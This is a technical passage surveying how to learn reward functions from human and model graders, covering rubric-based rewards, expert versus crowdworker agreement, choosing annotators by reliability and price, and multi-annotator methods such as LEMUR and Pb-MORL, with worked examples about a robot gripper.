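Because experts' time is scarce, some researchers ask experts only to write the criteria and have other people, or a model, apply them. An engineer might specify that the gripper's force must stay below 40 newtons and that its fingers must not slide along the part. Anyone with the sensor log and the video could check both. A list of such criteria, often with weights, is called a rubric.

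Yuan and colleagues used written rules in this way for a simulated car making a left turn. Their instructions put reaching the finish and avoiding collisions ahead of speed. Crowd workers matched the experts' labels more often when they also saw five worked examples. Agreement reached 98% once the researchers discarded labels from people who did badly on pairs that experts had already labelled. Without this screening, agreement would be lower.

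Most work on rubrics concerns language models, with a second model as the judge. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward for an answer as the weighted share of the items it satisfies:

r = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

The value cⱼ is 1 if the judge finds item j satisfied and 0 if not. The weights wⱼ are 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a named pitfall. An answer that satisfies an essential item and avoids a pitfall but misses an important item scores 1.9/2.6, or 0.73. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. That version performed best overall, but a low score is harder to trace to a particular item.

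In the main experiments, a language model wrote the rubrics from reference answers. A smaller experiment included rubrics by physicians. The researchers trained a model on about 3,500 medical prompts and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI released in 2025.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
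| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Every rubric improved on the plain rating by at least eight points. The physicians' rubrics did no better than those a model wrote from reference answers, even though physicians also wrote the test criteria. A good reference answer may already contain much of the knowledge an expert would put into a rubric. For a robot, the equivalent might be a demonstration approved by an engineer, but it wouldn't by itself show which of its features protect the gripper.

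*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent trained with very little expert labelling. The agent rewrites a user's question before a search system looks for documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades under four headings, such as whether the rewrite kept the meaning and the important names. The researchers turned these explanations into a rubric for a judge model, checked that the judge ranked rewrites as the experts did, and combined its scores with an automatic measure of search success.

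With the rubric, the answer appeared in the top three results for up to 74.0% of questions. The automatic measure alone gave 71.9%, no better than leaving the questions unchanged, so the gain came from the experts' criteria. But the test used general-knowledge questions, while the method is intended for fields such as finance, so it provides little evidence about how well 100 examples can capture specialist knowledge. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes larger experiments that used expert-written items as rewards for models of 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, with benefits that carried over to agent tests outside the training data.

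### Agreement between experts and graders

Delegating the checking works only if the grader applies each criterion as the expert would. The most evidence on this comes from HealthBench, which, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), pairs 5,000 conversations with 48,562 criteria written by physicians. Physicians also graded a sample of answers against 34 broader criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgments of whether an answer met a criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, although most cases had only two graders.

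HealthBench's own grader, the language model GPT-4.1, has a macro-F1 of 0.709 when its answers are compared with the physicians'. Macro-F1 is the average of two accuracy scores, one for "met" and one for "not met", so a grader that always answered "met" would score only about 0.44, even though physicians marked 77% of cases as met. Perfect agreement would score 1. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on 3,000 cases and got 0.707. *MeditronFO* (2026) used a different model as the grader and got 0.698, compared with 0.672 when it scored each physician against the others.

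By this measure, a model can stand in for a physician as well as another physician can, which is a modest standard because the physicians often disagree. *MeditronFO* also found that its grader was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria specific to one conversation and stricter on the general ones. Replacing the grader can therefore raise the reward for some criteria and lower it for others, so no single correction will undo the change.

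Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strict each physician was explained 2.4% of the variation in physicians' judgments, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer cases would reduce disagreement only a little, since missing context and ambiguity explained about 3% of the variation.

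Breaking criteria into smaller items may help more. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared a health-advice grader that used broad principles with one that used specific yes-or-no items. The specific items raised agreement with a panel of six experts from 0.43 to 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A question such as "Did the gripper's force exceed 40 newtons?" should likewise produce fewer disagreements than "Was the gripper handled well?"

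### What the extra questions cost

The first drawback is that asking several questions about each pair of videos takes more time, though the increase is smaller than the number of questions suggests. Annotators watch each pair only once, and Torne and colleagues found that they gave labels about 1.85 times as fast when they answered several questions per pair. At that rate, a pair with five questions takes about 2.7 times as long as a pair with one. If the project needs an engineer only to judge wear, the other four questions take up expensive time, so it matters who gets which question.

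Adding criteria also helps less as the list grows. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a Chinese medical test with 30 yes-or-no criteria for each case. In a pilot, shorter lists missed essential content and longer ones drew attention to minor details. When physicians answered 285 of the cases themselves, other physicians found that their answers met only 34% of the criteria. Training an agent to satisfy the whole list would therefore push it toward answers quite different from those physicians normally write.

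It is worse when nobody names a criterion at all. If no one asks about wear, the reward vector has no entry for it, and the agent can wear out the gripper without penalty. Letting annotators write their own criteria reduces this risk. In the toast task they used 41 labels, which the researchers grouped into six topics. In the shorts task, annotators shifted their attention over successive rounds from whether the robot made each fold to wrinkles and alignment. But annotators can name only what they notice, and most wear isn't visible in a video.

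Rubrics have the same weakness. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing all the pitfall items left their model's score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that a model writing a rubric struggles to foresee the failures that matter. Bansal and colleagues warn that a few experts' blind spots can affect everything the trained agent does. An overall question offers some protection, because an annotator who sees the robot knock over a cup can mark that attempt down even if no criterion covers it. A designer could keep one overall question on the form and look for pairs where the named criteria predict the wrong answer to it.

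Criteria can also overlap. In the walker experiment, annotators had to mark a clip down for falling or shaking under both "stride" and "human resemblance", so one fall could count twice. Of the ten criteria for folding shorts, six concern the quality or wrinkles of individual folds. A simple average would give those six 60% of the weight, whether or not anyone intended it. Conditioning the policy on every score avoids averaging, but a user can then ask for combinations that make no sense, such as a perfect stride with very little human resemblance.

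Finally, an annotator's overall impression can affect every answer. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the term to a study from 1920. Suppose an engineer who normally prefers Y on wear 95% of the time answers a fifth of the wear questions by general impression, which favours X 90% of the time. Y's share of the wear labels then falls to 78%, and the reward gap shrinks from 2.94 to 1.27. More labels from the same engineer would not correct the error, and nobody could detect it from the record, because the stored criterion would still be "wear".

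Studies of other kinds of labelling suggest that the effect can be large. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that people comparing AI-generated images ranked attractive faces higher, and that reward models learned this bias. The bias was weaker in a reward model whose annotators described and rated each image before ranking them, so specific questions may reduce the halo effect in an overall choice. Language models can show the effect too. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), telling a language model that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed a business shifted its ratings of the business model by 12 to 13 percentage points.

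A designer could test for the same effect in a robot project by giving two groups of engineers identical force readings, then showing one group a video in which the robot places the part and the other a video in which it drops the part afterwards. If the groups' answers about wear differ, task success is influencing them. Asking the questions of different people, or on different days, should weaken the effect, but annotators would then have to watch the videos again, losing the time saved by asking everything at once.

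## Matching questions to annotators' expertise

Once a project records the criterion for every label, it can send each question to the people best able to answer it. Engineers cost more than operators, so the benefit depends on which questions experts answer differently from other people, and by how much.

### Expert and non-expert labels compared

Most direct comparisons of experts and crowdworkers come from text. In MultiPref, a public collection of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers, two crowdworkers and two experts judged every pair. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the experts had a graduate degree in the relevant field. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined the 2,885 pairs on which both the experts and the crowdworkers agreed among themselves. The two groups' verdicts differed on 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs, and in the other disagreements one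 group called a tie.

These figures don't show that the experts were right, because the pairs have no known correct answer. They also don't isolate the effect of expertise. The two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time across the whole collection, so another two experts might also have differed from the first two on many pairs. MultiPref has too few experts per pair to check this.

Experts and crowdworkers ranked the six chatbots in the same order, because most of their differences cancelled out in the averages. Jha expects these differences to affect reward models more, since reward models learn from individual labels, but did not test this. Predicting which pairs need an expert would also be hard, because the two groups disagreed about as often when the chatbots were far apart in quality as when they were close. Language models may not be able to replace experts as judges. All three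 that Jha tried agreed with the crowdworkers more than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points.

For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited people with relevant degrees to compare answers to science questions, and software engineers to compare answers about code. Agreement, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, was 0.894 for science and 0.897 for code, almost the same as the 0.896 for general questions, which required no special background. But the researchers kept only the three most similar labels for each pair of answers and discarded pairs with large remaining disagreement, which raises all three numbers. Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref without such filtering. The specialists and generalists also judged different questions, so the figures can't show what specialist knowledge added.

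Non-experts did well at labelling hate speech in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026). An expert relabelled 120 TikTok items without seeing the labels from a small group of screened crowdworkers, and matched the crowdworkers' majority label on 88.3% of the items. The expert agreed with them on 96.3% of the items they had labelled unanimously.

Experts sometimes disagree with each other, which affects when they are worth paying for. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared groups of people who classified texts by a written rule. On texts that language models classified consistently, experts agreed with each other 93% of the time and crowdworkers much less often. On texts that divided the models, agreement among experts fell to 60%, while agreement among crowdworkers stayed about as low. The experts' advantage in consistency was largest on the clearer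 texts. On an ambiguous text, a project that pays for a second expert may get another opinion without resolving the ambiguity.

*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) rates expert labels above those of students, crowdworkers and a language model, but the project had only one expert, who did not have time to label everything.

For robots, the closest comparison is in Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023), *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*. A simulated agent had to find its way through four rooms, and annotators judged which of two positions was closer to its goal. The researchers trained the agent on labels from four sources:

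| Source | People | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 66 | 445 |
| Volunteers, mostly experts in computer science and robotics | 29 | 752 |
| One acquaintance with no technical background | 1 | 327 |
| One expert who knew the project well | 1 | 341 |

The agent learned from every source, and the researchers saw no loss of performance with non-experts. The comparison is rough because the groups gave different numbers of labels and did not judge identical pairs. The method also tolerates mistakes, since it uses the labels only to choose intermediate goals and learns how to reach them from the agent's own experience. Screening also helped. Four of every twelve questions had known answers, and the researchers discarded 12 of the original 78 crowdworkers. They paid 50 cents for twelve questions, so each of the eight usable answers cost about 6 cents.

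In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023), 109 non-experts in 13 countries gave 2,678 labels for a simulated kitchen robot. The robot learned better from their labels than from a scripted annotator's, probably because the reward used to generate the scripted labels was too simple.

In both robot studies, annotators judged progress that anyone could see. They were not asked about anything like wear, which non-experts would have had to guess, so the studies' success is little evidence of how well a crowd would judge a technical criterion.

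### Expertise that varies with the question

Daniels-Koch and Freedman give the standard formal description of this problem. They calculate an annotator's rationality coefficient separately for each pair of segments:

β(X, Y) = exp(−‖b([g(X), g(Y)] − c)‖²)

The function g summarises a segment, for example by the arm's average speed. The annotator's reliability β is 1 at the centre c, which marks the kind of pair they know best, and approaches 0 far from it. The parameter b sets how fast β falls with distance from c.

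Suppose g is speed on a scale from 0 to 1 and b is 3. One engineer specialises in slow movements, with a centre at (0.2, 0.2), and another in fast ones, with a centre at (0.8, 0.8). If two fast attempts differ in reward by 2, the second engineer picks the better one with probability σ(2), or 0.88. If a fast attempt and a slow one differ by the same amount, both engineers have a β of 0.04 and pick the better one 52% of the time. Attempts X and Y are a pair of this kind, so neither specialist could compare them reliably. Daniels-Koch and Freedman call questions about such pairs inter-domain queries.

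The researchers tested PEBBLE, the training method described earlier, with four scripted annotators whose centres covered different parts of the range. The system chose pairs of segments by how much several reward networks disagreed about them, by how similar the two segments were, or by a mixture of the two. Choosing similar segments reduces the number of inter-domain queries. For each pair, the system picked either a random annotator or the one with the highest β. The table gives the final reward, with the standard deviation over five runs.

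| Annotator | Choice of pairs | Cartpole balance | Walker walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Disagreement | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Highest β | Disagreement | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Highest β | Similarity | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Highest β | Both | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

On walker walk, asking the most expert annotator raised the reward from 259 to 890, an increase of nearly seven times the standard error of the difference. On cartpole, where the system balances a pole on a moving cart, the increase from 396 to 756 is only about 1.7 standard errors, so its size is uncertain with only five runs. The differences between ways of choosing pairs are mostly too small to interpret.

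The system could pick the best annotator because the researchers gave it each annotator's true β function. They acknowledge that nobody has this information about real people. The experiment therefore measures the gain from knowing expertise perfectly, and leaves open how much of that gain would remain if the system had to estimate expertise from the labels. The baseline is also weak because it treats every label as equally reliable. A baseline that still assigned questions at random but gave less weight to labels with a low β might have recovered part of the gain.

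### What a known annotator's answer is worth

The most reliable annotator isn't always the best one to ask, even when everyone charges the same. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* proposes asking the annotator whose answer is expected to leave the smallest error in the learned reward. The method keeps a probability distribution over reward functions and assumes each annotator's β is known. For a given pair, it calculates how each annotator's possible answers would change the distribution, and from that the expected error. After the chosen annotator answers, it updates the distribution and moves on to the next pair.

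The rule sometimes picks a less reliable annotator, for the reason given earlier: mistakes on close pairs reveal how close they are. A standard measure called Fisher information puts a number on this. If p is the chance that the annotator picks the better segment, one answer carries

information about the reward gap = β²p(1 − p)

For a true gap of 1, this gives:

| β | Chance of picking the better segment | Information per answer |
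|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.17 |

A hundred answers at β = 2.4 would give an estimate of the gap with a standard error of 0.15. With a hundred answers at β = 5, the standard error would be 0.25, because almost all the answers would be the same.

In the experiment, 21 scripted annotators with β between 0 and 4 compared restaurants described by three features. Over 100 questions, choosing annotators with the rule gave a more accurate estimate of the reward than always asking the annotator with the highest β, picking annotators at random, or always asking one with β = 1. The rule chose reliable annotators first, to establish which features were good or bad, and then noisier ones, to measure how much each feature mattered.

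The result depends on annotators making fewer mistakes as the gap grows. Operators who can't see wear are as likely to be wrong about severe wear as about slight wear, so their β is 0 and their answers provide no information. The result therefore doesn't justify asking operators about wear.

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) chooses the question and the annotator together, and lets expertise depend on the subject of the question. It picks the pair that most reduces the joint uncertainty of all the reward model's parameters, using a criterion called D-optimality, which extends the measure above. In its tests, this worked better than choosing only the questions, choosing only the annotators, or choosing both at random.

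### A selection rule with prices

The rules above ignore the cost of an answer. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) assigns each annotator a price and subtracts it from the agent's reward whenever the agent asks that annotator a question. A simple version of the idea looks only one question ahead.

Suppose a factory must choose between fast placements like X and slow ones like Y, and wants the kind that wears the gripper less. The right choice saves $100 in repairs. An engineer answers questions about wear correctly 95% of the time and charges $10 per answer. A technician is right 60% of the time and charges $1. The rule then works as follows:

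1. Write down the current belief. Say there is a 60% chance that Y causes less wear.
2. Find the value of deciding now. Choosing Y is right 60% of the time, so it saves $60 on average.
3. For each annotator, use Bayes' rule to work out the belief after each possible answer. If the engineer says Y, the chance that Y causes less wear rises to 97%. If the engineer says X, it falls to 7%. After the technician's answer, it would be 69% or 50%.
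4. Find the average saving after the answer. The factory would follow the engineer either way and be right 95% of the time, saving $95. The technician's answer would never give it a reason to prefer X, so the average saving stays at $60.
5. Subtract the saving from step 2 and the annotator's price. The engineer's answer is worth $95 − $60 − $10 = $25, and the technician's is worth −$1.
6. Ask the annotator with the highest positive value. If no value is positive, stop asking and decide.

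Under this rule, the factory should ask the engineer. If the right choice saved only $20, the engineer's answer would be worth $7 before the fee and −$3 after it, and the factory should choose Y without asking anyone.

Looking only one question ahead can also make the rule stop too early. One answer from the technician is worth nothing, but ten independent answers of the same quality would raise the chance of a correct choice from 60% to about 75%. Together they would be worth $15 and cost $10. If no engineer were available, the rule would stop before the first answer and miss that gain.

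### Planning several questions ahead

Freedman and colleagues avoid this problem by planning over many steps. At each step, their agent either acts, which earns a reward it can't see, or pays an annotator to compare two randomly chosen outcomes. A search algorithm simulates many possible sequences of actions and answers, then picks the step with the highest expected total. The agent can therefore ask more questions when the answers might change its later actions.

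In the main test, the agent recommends conferences to a student and can ask three professors which kinds of paper are more relevant. The professors have β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. Over 25 runs on each of 20 versions of the problem, the planning agent earned more reward than agents that gathered all their answers first, and learned the relevance scores more accurately. It also did much better than a version that couldn't choose which professor to ask.

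The comparison favors the planner because the simpler agents relied on the middle professor, whose β is 0.01. In the example, scores run from 1 to 8, and that professor is right only 52% of the time even when the gap is widest. A simpler agent that asked the third professor would have been a much stronger competitor. The professors also charged nothing, so an agent that asked a question lost only the chance to make a recommendation.

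A second experiment, on choosing a vaccine, did include prices. The "annotators" were tests for COVID-19: a symptom survey at $1.20, an antigen test at $42 and a laboratory test at $62, with accuracies taken from published data. The planning agent found the best vaccine and used few expensive tests. An agent that vaccinated at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more reward because it paid for no tests, but it never learned which vaccine was best. Whether questions are worth their cost therefore depends on how long the agent will use what it learns.

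Freedman and colleagues supply each annotator's reliability, β, in advance or estimate it from answers to a common pair, so the planner does not learn it as it goes along. They note that the agent could treat β as another unknown, but this would make planning harder. Their method also keeps a table of possible reward values, which would not be practical for a neural reward model. They warn that if estimates of β are biased against some group, the system may seldom ask that group's members and so collect little evidence that could correct the estimates.

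Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose which actions to ask about, but not which annotator to ask. Four simulated trainers, who are right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time, judge single actions as right or wrong. The system estimates their reliability during training and requests feedback on the actions whose optimality is most uncertain. This feedback supplements the agent's ordinary reward.

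In a medical simulator, the agent controlled the insulin of three virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. Feedback on randomly chosen actions raised the share of time that blood sugar stayed in the healthy range by 13 to 24 percentage points. Choosing uncertain actions for feedback instead added another 5 to 8 points. In simple games, choosing uncertain actions helped most when success depended on a few critical moves, and made little difference when many routes led to the goal. In a robot project, questions about the moment the gripper touches a part might likewise be more useful than questions about its approach.

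If a project can measure outcomes, it can use them to learn in which situations each adviser is reliable. *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2023) does this with a decision tree. The tree divides situations by features such as a patient's symptoms, and keeps a division only if weighting the advisers differently on each side would have earned more reward than using the same weights for both. The advisers estimate how good each option is, so the method would need changes to handle comparisons. In the gripper example, the outcome might be the wear measured after a thousand placements, which would take a long time to collect. Without such measurements, a system has to estimate reliability from the labels themselves.

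### Dividing a budget between operators and an engineer

Suppose an operator charges $1 per answer and an engineer $10. Both can judge task success, but only the engineer can judge wear. The engineer is right 95% of the time on either question. The table compares one engineer with a majority vote of nine operators, who together cost $1 less, assuming the operators' mistakes are independent.

| Accuracy of each operator | Majority of nine operators ($9) | One engineer ($10) |
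|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 95% |
| 75% | 95.1% | 95% |
| 60% | 73.3% | 95% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 95% |

If operators judge task success with more than about 75% accuracy, the break-even point, paying an engineer to answer the same question wastes money. At 90% accuracy, the majority answer of three operators is right 97% of the time and costs $3. Operators are only 50% accurate at judging wear, so no number of them can replace the engineer on that question.

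With a budget of $1,000 and operators who are 90% accurate on task success, the project could divide the work in several ways:

| Who answers | Cost per pair | Pairs | Accuracy on success | Accuracy on wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer answers both questions | $20 | 50 | 95% | 95% |
| One operator answers both questions | $2 | 500 | 90% | 50% |
| One operator on success, engineer on wear | $11 | 90 | 90% | 95% |
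| Three operators on success, engineer on wear | $13 | 76 | 97% | 95% |

Having the engineer answer every question costs $500 for 50 labels on task success. Asking three operators about each pair would have given more accurate labels for $150. The cheapest plan covers 500 pairs but provides no information about wear.

The engineer's extra answer may cost less than $10, since the engineer has already watched the video. At the speeds Torne and colleagues measured, each additional question takes roughly 40% as long as the first. The engineer's two answers would then cost about $14 per pair, so the budget would cover 70 pairs. Either way of splitting the work would still cover more pairs, so having the engineer answer both questions would still waste some money, but less.

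An engineer's label on task success can still be worth buying if the operators all make the same mistakes. Suppose the camera angle makes a loose part look firmly placed in 10% of pairs. The operators will be wrong about those pairs no matter how many of them are asked, but the engineer, who can read the force sensor, could catch the error. Asking the engineer about task success on 30 randomly chosen pairs, while they are judging wear anyway, would cost about $130, and there is a 96% chance that at least one of those pairs would be misleading.

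A common alternative is to ask several cheap annotators first and send a pair to the expert only if they disagree. Three operators who are each 90% accurate split on task success for 27% of pairs. If the engineer decides those pairs, the average cost is $5.70 and the accuracy is 98.6%. Five operators without the engineer would reach 99.1% for $5. Sending split votes to the engineer is therefore worthwhile only if the operators split on pairs that are hard for them but easy for the engineer. The evidence from text is mixed. In the hate-speech study, the expert agreed with the crowd more often when the crowd was unanimous, but in the classification study, experts also disagreed with each other on the harder texts.

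The system should send questions about wear directly to the engineer, without polling the operators first. Three operators who are guessing will still all agree on a quarter of the pairs. A system that consulted the engineer only when the operators disagreed would accept those answers, and half of them would be wrong.

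## A separate reward model for each annotator

When operators answer the questions about task success and an engineer answers those about wear, LEMUR (Adikari et al., 2026) fits one reward model to the operators' labels and another to the engineer's. It then trains several policies that weight the two learned rewards differently.

LEMUR divides labels by annotator rather than by criterion. The two divisions are the same only if each annotator judges a single criterion. If five operators judge task success, a project would do better to treat them as one annotator than to fit five reward models, each to a fifth of the labels. An engineer who answers questions about both success and wear would have to count as two annotators.

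### How LEMUR trains an agent

LEMUR extends PEBBLE, the single-annotator method by Lee and colleagues, from which it takes exploration before labelling and the relabelling of old experience. Training runs as follows:

1. Before anyone labels anything, the agent explores for 50,000 to 100,000 steps. Its reward for reaching a state is the logarithm of the distance to the k-th nearest state it has visited, so unfamiliar states pay more.
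2. The system picks pairs of 50-step segments at random from this experience, and each annotator labels 200 to 500 pairs.
3. Each annotator's reward model learns from that annotator's labels alone. The models are small networks with three hidden layers of 256 units, and they share no parameters.
4. LEMUR stores the agent's steps without rewards. Whenever a policy needs a batch of old steps to learn from, the current reward models score them.
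5. Six policies train on these scores, each with its own weights on the annotators. They all add their steps to one shared store, the replay buffer, and learn from each other's experience.
6. After a set number of steps, the system returns to step 2 for more labels.

Step 5 uses MORL/D, a framework that Felten introduced in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023). It splits a problem with several criteria into several problems, each with a single weighted reward. It also adjusts the policies' weights during training to keep them spread out.

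Annotators keep labelling throughout training, but every pair they see comes from the exploration in step 1, so nobody judges the trained policies. A similar restriction led to the endless Pong rallies in the 2017 experiment. LEMUR avoided such failures in its tests, perhaps because the rewards there depend on simple quantities like speed and effort, which a network can extrapolate from clumsy movement to fast running. Wear on the gripper might be harder to extrapolate, because an exploring arm may never grip a part firmly enough for the engineer to see what causes damage.

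### Three sets of weights

The main version of LEMUR assumes that annotators care about the same quantities but weight them differently. It uses three sets of weights, which are easy to confuse. The examples come from Cheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot runs and the quantities are speed and effort.

| Weights | What they apply to | What sets them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator profile, ωⱼ | Speed and effort | The researchers, once for each annotator | (0.6, 0.4) |
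| Query weight, ω | Speed and effort, for one label | A random draw near the profile | (0.65, 0.35) |
| Policy weight, wᵢ | The annotators' learned rewards | The training algorithm | (0.2, 0.8) |

The reward model for annotator j returns a vector with one entry per quantity. The query weight is not an input to the network, but it enters the Bradley–Terry model:

Pⱼ(X over Y | ω) = σ(ω · [Rⱼ(X) − Rⱼ(Y)])

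Here Rⱼ(X) is the sum of the vectors over the steps of segment X, and the dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Suppose the model gives a fast run (3, −2) and a slower one (1, −0.5). The difference is (2, −1.5). With a query weight of (0.6, 0.4), the dot product is 0.6, so the model predicts a 65% chance that the annotator prefers the fast run. With a weight of (0.4, 0.6), the dot product is −0.1, and the chance falls to 48%.

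If every label used the same weights, the labels would fix only one combination of speed and effort. A label with different weights constrains another combination, and two are enough to determine both entries. LEMUR therefore varies the query weight slightly between labels. For an annotator with the profile (0.6, 0.4), the weight on speed usually lies between 0.51 and 0.69, and about one query in eight puts more weight on effort than on speed. The scripted annotator uses the same weight to answer each query that the model receives for it.

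After fitting, LEMUR converts each annotator's vector Rⱼ into a single reward, rⱼ = ωⱼ · Rⱼ, where ωⱼ is that annotator's profile. With two annotators, policy i then maximises wᵢ₁r₁ + wᵢ₂r₂. A policy weight of (1, 0) counts only the first annotator's reward, and (0.5, 0.5) counts both equally. In the main Cheetah experiment, the profiles are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), so if the reward models are accurate, all six policies train with a weight on speed in the narrow range between 0.4 and 0.6.

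### Pb-MORL and the single consistent annotator

*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) uses an almost identical formula in its method, Pb-MORL. Pb-MORL also learns a reward vector, but it has only one reward model and assumes only one annotator. It assumes this annotator can compare any two segments under any weights, never changes their mind, and never gives cyclic answers. In each round of the experiments, a scripted annotator compared 300 pairs under ten different weightings, giving 3,000 labels. For each pair, a person would have to decide which segment is better if, say, speed counted for 37% and effort for 63%, then decide again for nine other weightings.

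Under these assumptions, Mu and colleagues prove that going through all possible weights recovers every outcome that is best for some weighted sum. They also prove that comparisons on one criterion at a time are enough to find the whole Pareto front of a given set of policies, including outcomes that aren't best for any weighted sum. This works because separate comparisons show whether one policy dominates another, meaning that it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. The second result suits human annotators much better because they don't have to imagine a weighting, but the training algorithm doesn't use it.

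In five simulated tasks, Pb-MORL mostly matched an agent trained on the true reward vector. The main exception was a grid game with rare rewards, where its hypervolume (explained below) was worse. In a highway-driving task, Pb-MORL did better than the agent trained on the true rewards, which Mu and colleagues attribute to guidance from the preferences. But a program computed those preferences from the true rewards, so they contained no extra information about good driving, and the learned reward was probably just easier to train on.

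Mu and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between people, such as aggressive and cautious drivers, as a difference in weights, so that one shared reward vector suits everyone. This requires the drivers to agree on how safe and how fast each manoeuvre is. An operator and an engineer may not agree on how much wear an attempt caused, because only the engineer can tell. LEMUR's separate networks allow for this, since each can learn a different measure of wear. Its experiments don't test that advantage, because the scripted annotators in each task all compute their answers from the same quantities.

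### Tasks and baselines

Adikari and colleagues used four simulated tasks, each with two scripted annotators:

| Task | Quantities | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | Approach to the pad, landing, main-engine fuel, side-engine fuel | (0.6, 0.05, 0.3, 0.05) | (0.6, 0.05, 0.05, 0.3) |
| Hopper | Speed, height, effort | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) |
| Cheetah | Speed, effort | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
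| Closing a drawer with a robot arm | Progress, effort | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |

According to their profiles, both LunarLander annotators care most about approaching the pad, and they differ only over which engine's fuel matters more. The researchers, however, describe the task as a conflict between an annotator who wants stable landings and one who wants to save fuel.

They compared LEMUR with five other methods. The "Utilitarian" baseline learns a reward model for each annotator, as LEMUR does, but trains one policy on the average of those models. The "Naive" baseline trains one policy on a single reward model fitted to everyone's labels. Pb-MORL, adapted to two annotators, trains six policies on a pooled reward vector. FPbRL trains one policy on a reward vector, whose components it combines by a rule that favours the worse-off annotator. *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based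 Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, 2026) describes a later version of FPbRL and tests it with scripted annotators who are short-sighted or make mistakes. MORAL, a method from 2022, infers a reward for each annotator from expert demonstrations and uses comparisons only to weight those rewards. They also trained LEMUR's agent on the true rewards, as an "Oracle", to show what is achievable.

In every task, LEMUR came closest to the Oracle on both annotators' true rewards. Returns for the averaging and pooling baselines stayed low and flat throughout training. Pb-MORL and FPbRL improved but remained behind LEMUR. On Hopper, MORAL improved until the middle of training and then declined. LEMUR also came closest to the Oracle's success rate at closing the drawer.

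The comparison with FPbRL is partly a comparison of training algorithms. On the three tasks with continuous actions, FPbRL used PPO, which learns only from fresh experience, while LEMUR used an algorithm that reuses old experience. When Adikari and colleagues trained LEMUR and the Oracle with PPO on Cheetah, both learned far more slowly. They reasonably kept PPO for FPbRL because its fairness rule depends on PPO, but this means FPbRL's slow progress may have little to do with its rewards.

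MORAL's decline also has more than one possible explanation. The researchers attribute it to the reward models staying fixed during training while the policy moves on to unfamiliar behaviour. LEMUR keeps updating its models, but the new labels all concern the same early exploration, so its models also learn little about the unfamiliar behaviour.

### The best of six policies

For each annotator, the researchers recorded the highest return among the last nine training episodes. LEMUR's episodes could come from any of its six policies, which gives it an advantage over baselines with only one. For example, if six policies vary around an average return of 4,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the best of them will average about 4,630, over 600 points more than a single policy of the same average quality. Pb-MORL also has six policies, so LEMUR doesn't have this advantage over it. Picking the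 best of six also couldn't turn a flat curve into a rising one, so it explains only part of LEMUR's lead over the averaging baseline.

The two annotators' scores can also come from different policies. In the gripper example, the operators might get a high score from a fast, rough policy and the engineer from a slow, gentle one, but a factory with one robot has to choose between them. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) recommends scoring a set of policies by what each user can get from it, which makes sense when different users can run different policies. When they must share one policy, the two best scores together overstate what they will get. For Cheetah, the researchers also scored individual policies with a fairness measure, and LEMUR scored better than Pb-MORL.

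### Hypervolume and sparsity

Two other measures describe the whole set of policies. With two criteria, hypervolume is the total area of the rectangles between a fixed reference point and each policy's outcome, counting overlaps once. If the policies produce attempts X and Y, with rewards of (0.9, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.8), and the reference point is (0, 0), X covers 0.18 and Y adds 0.36, for a hypervolume of 0.54. A third attempt at (0.8, 0.5) would raise it to 0.60.

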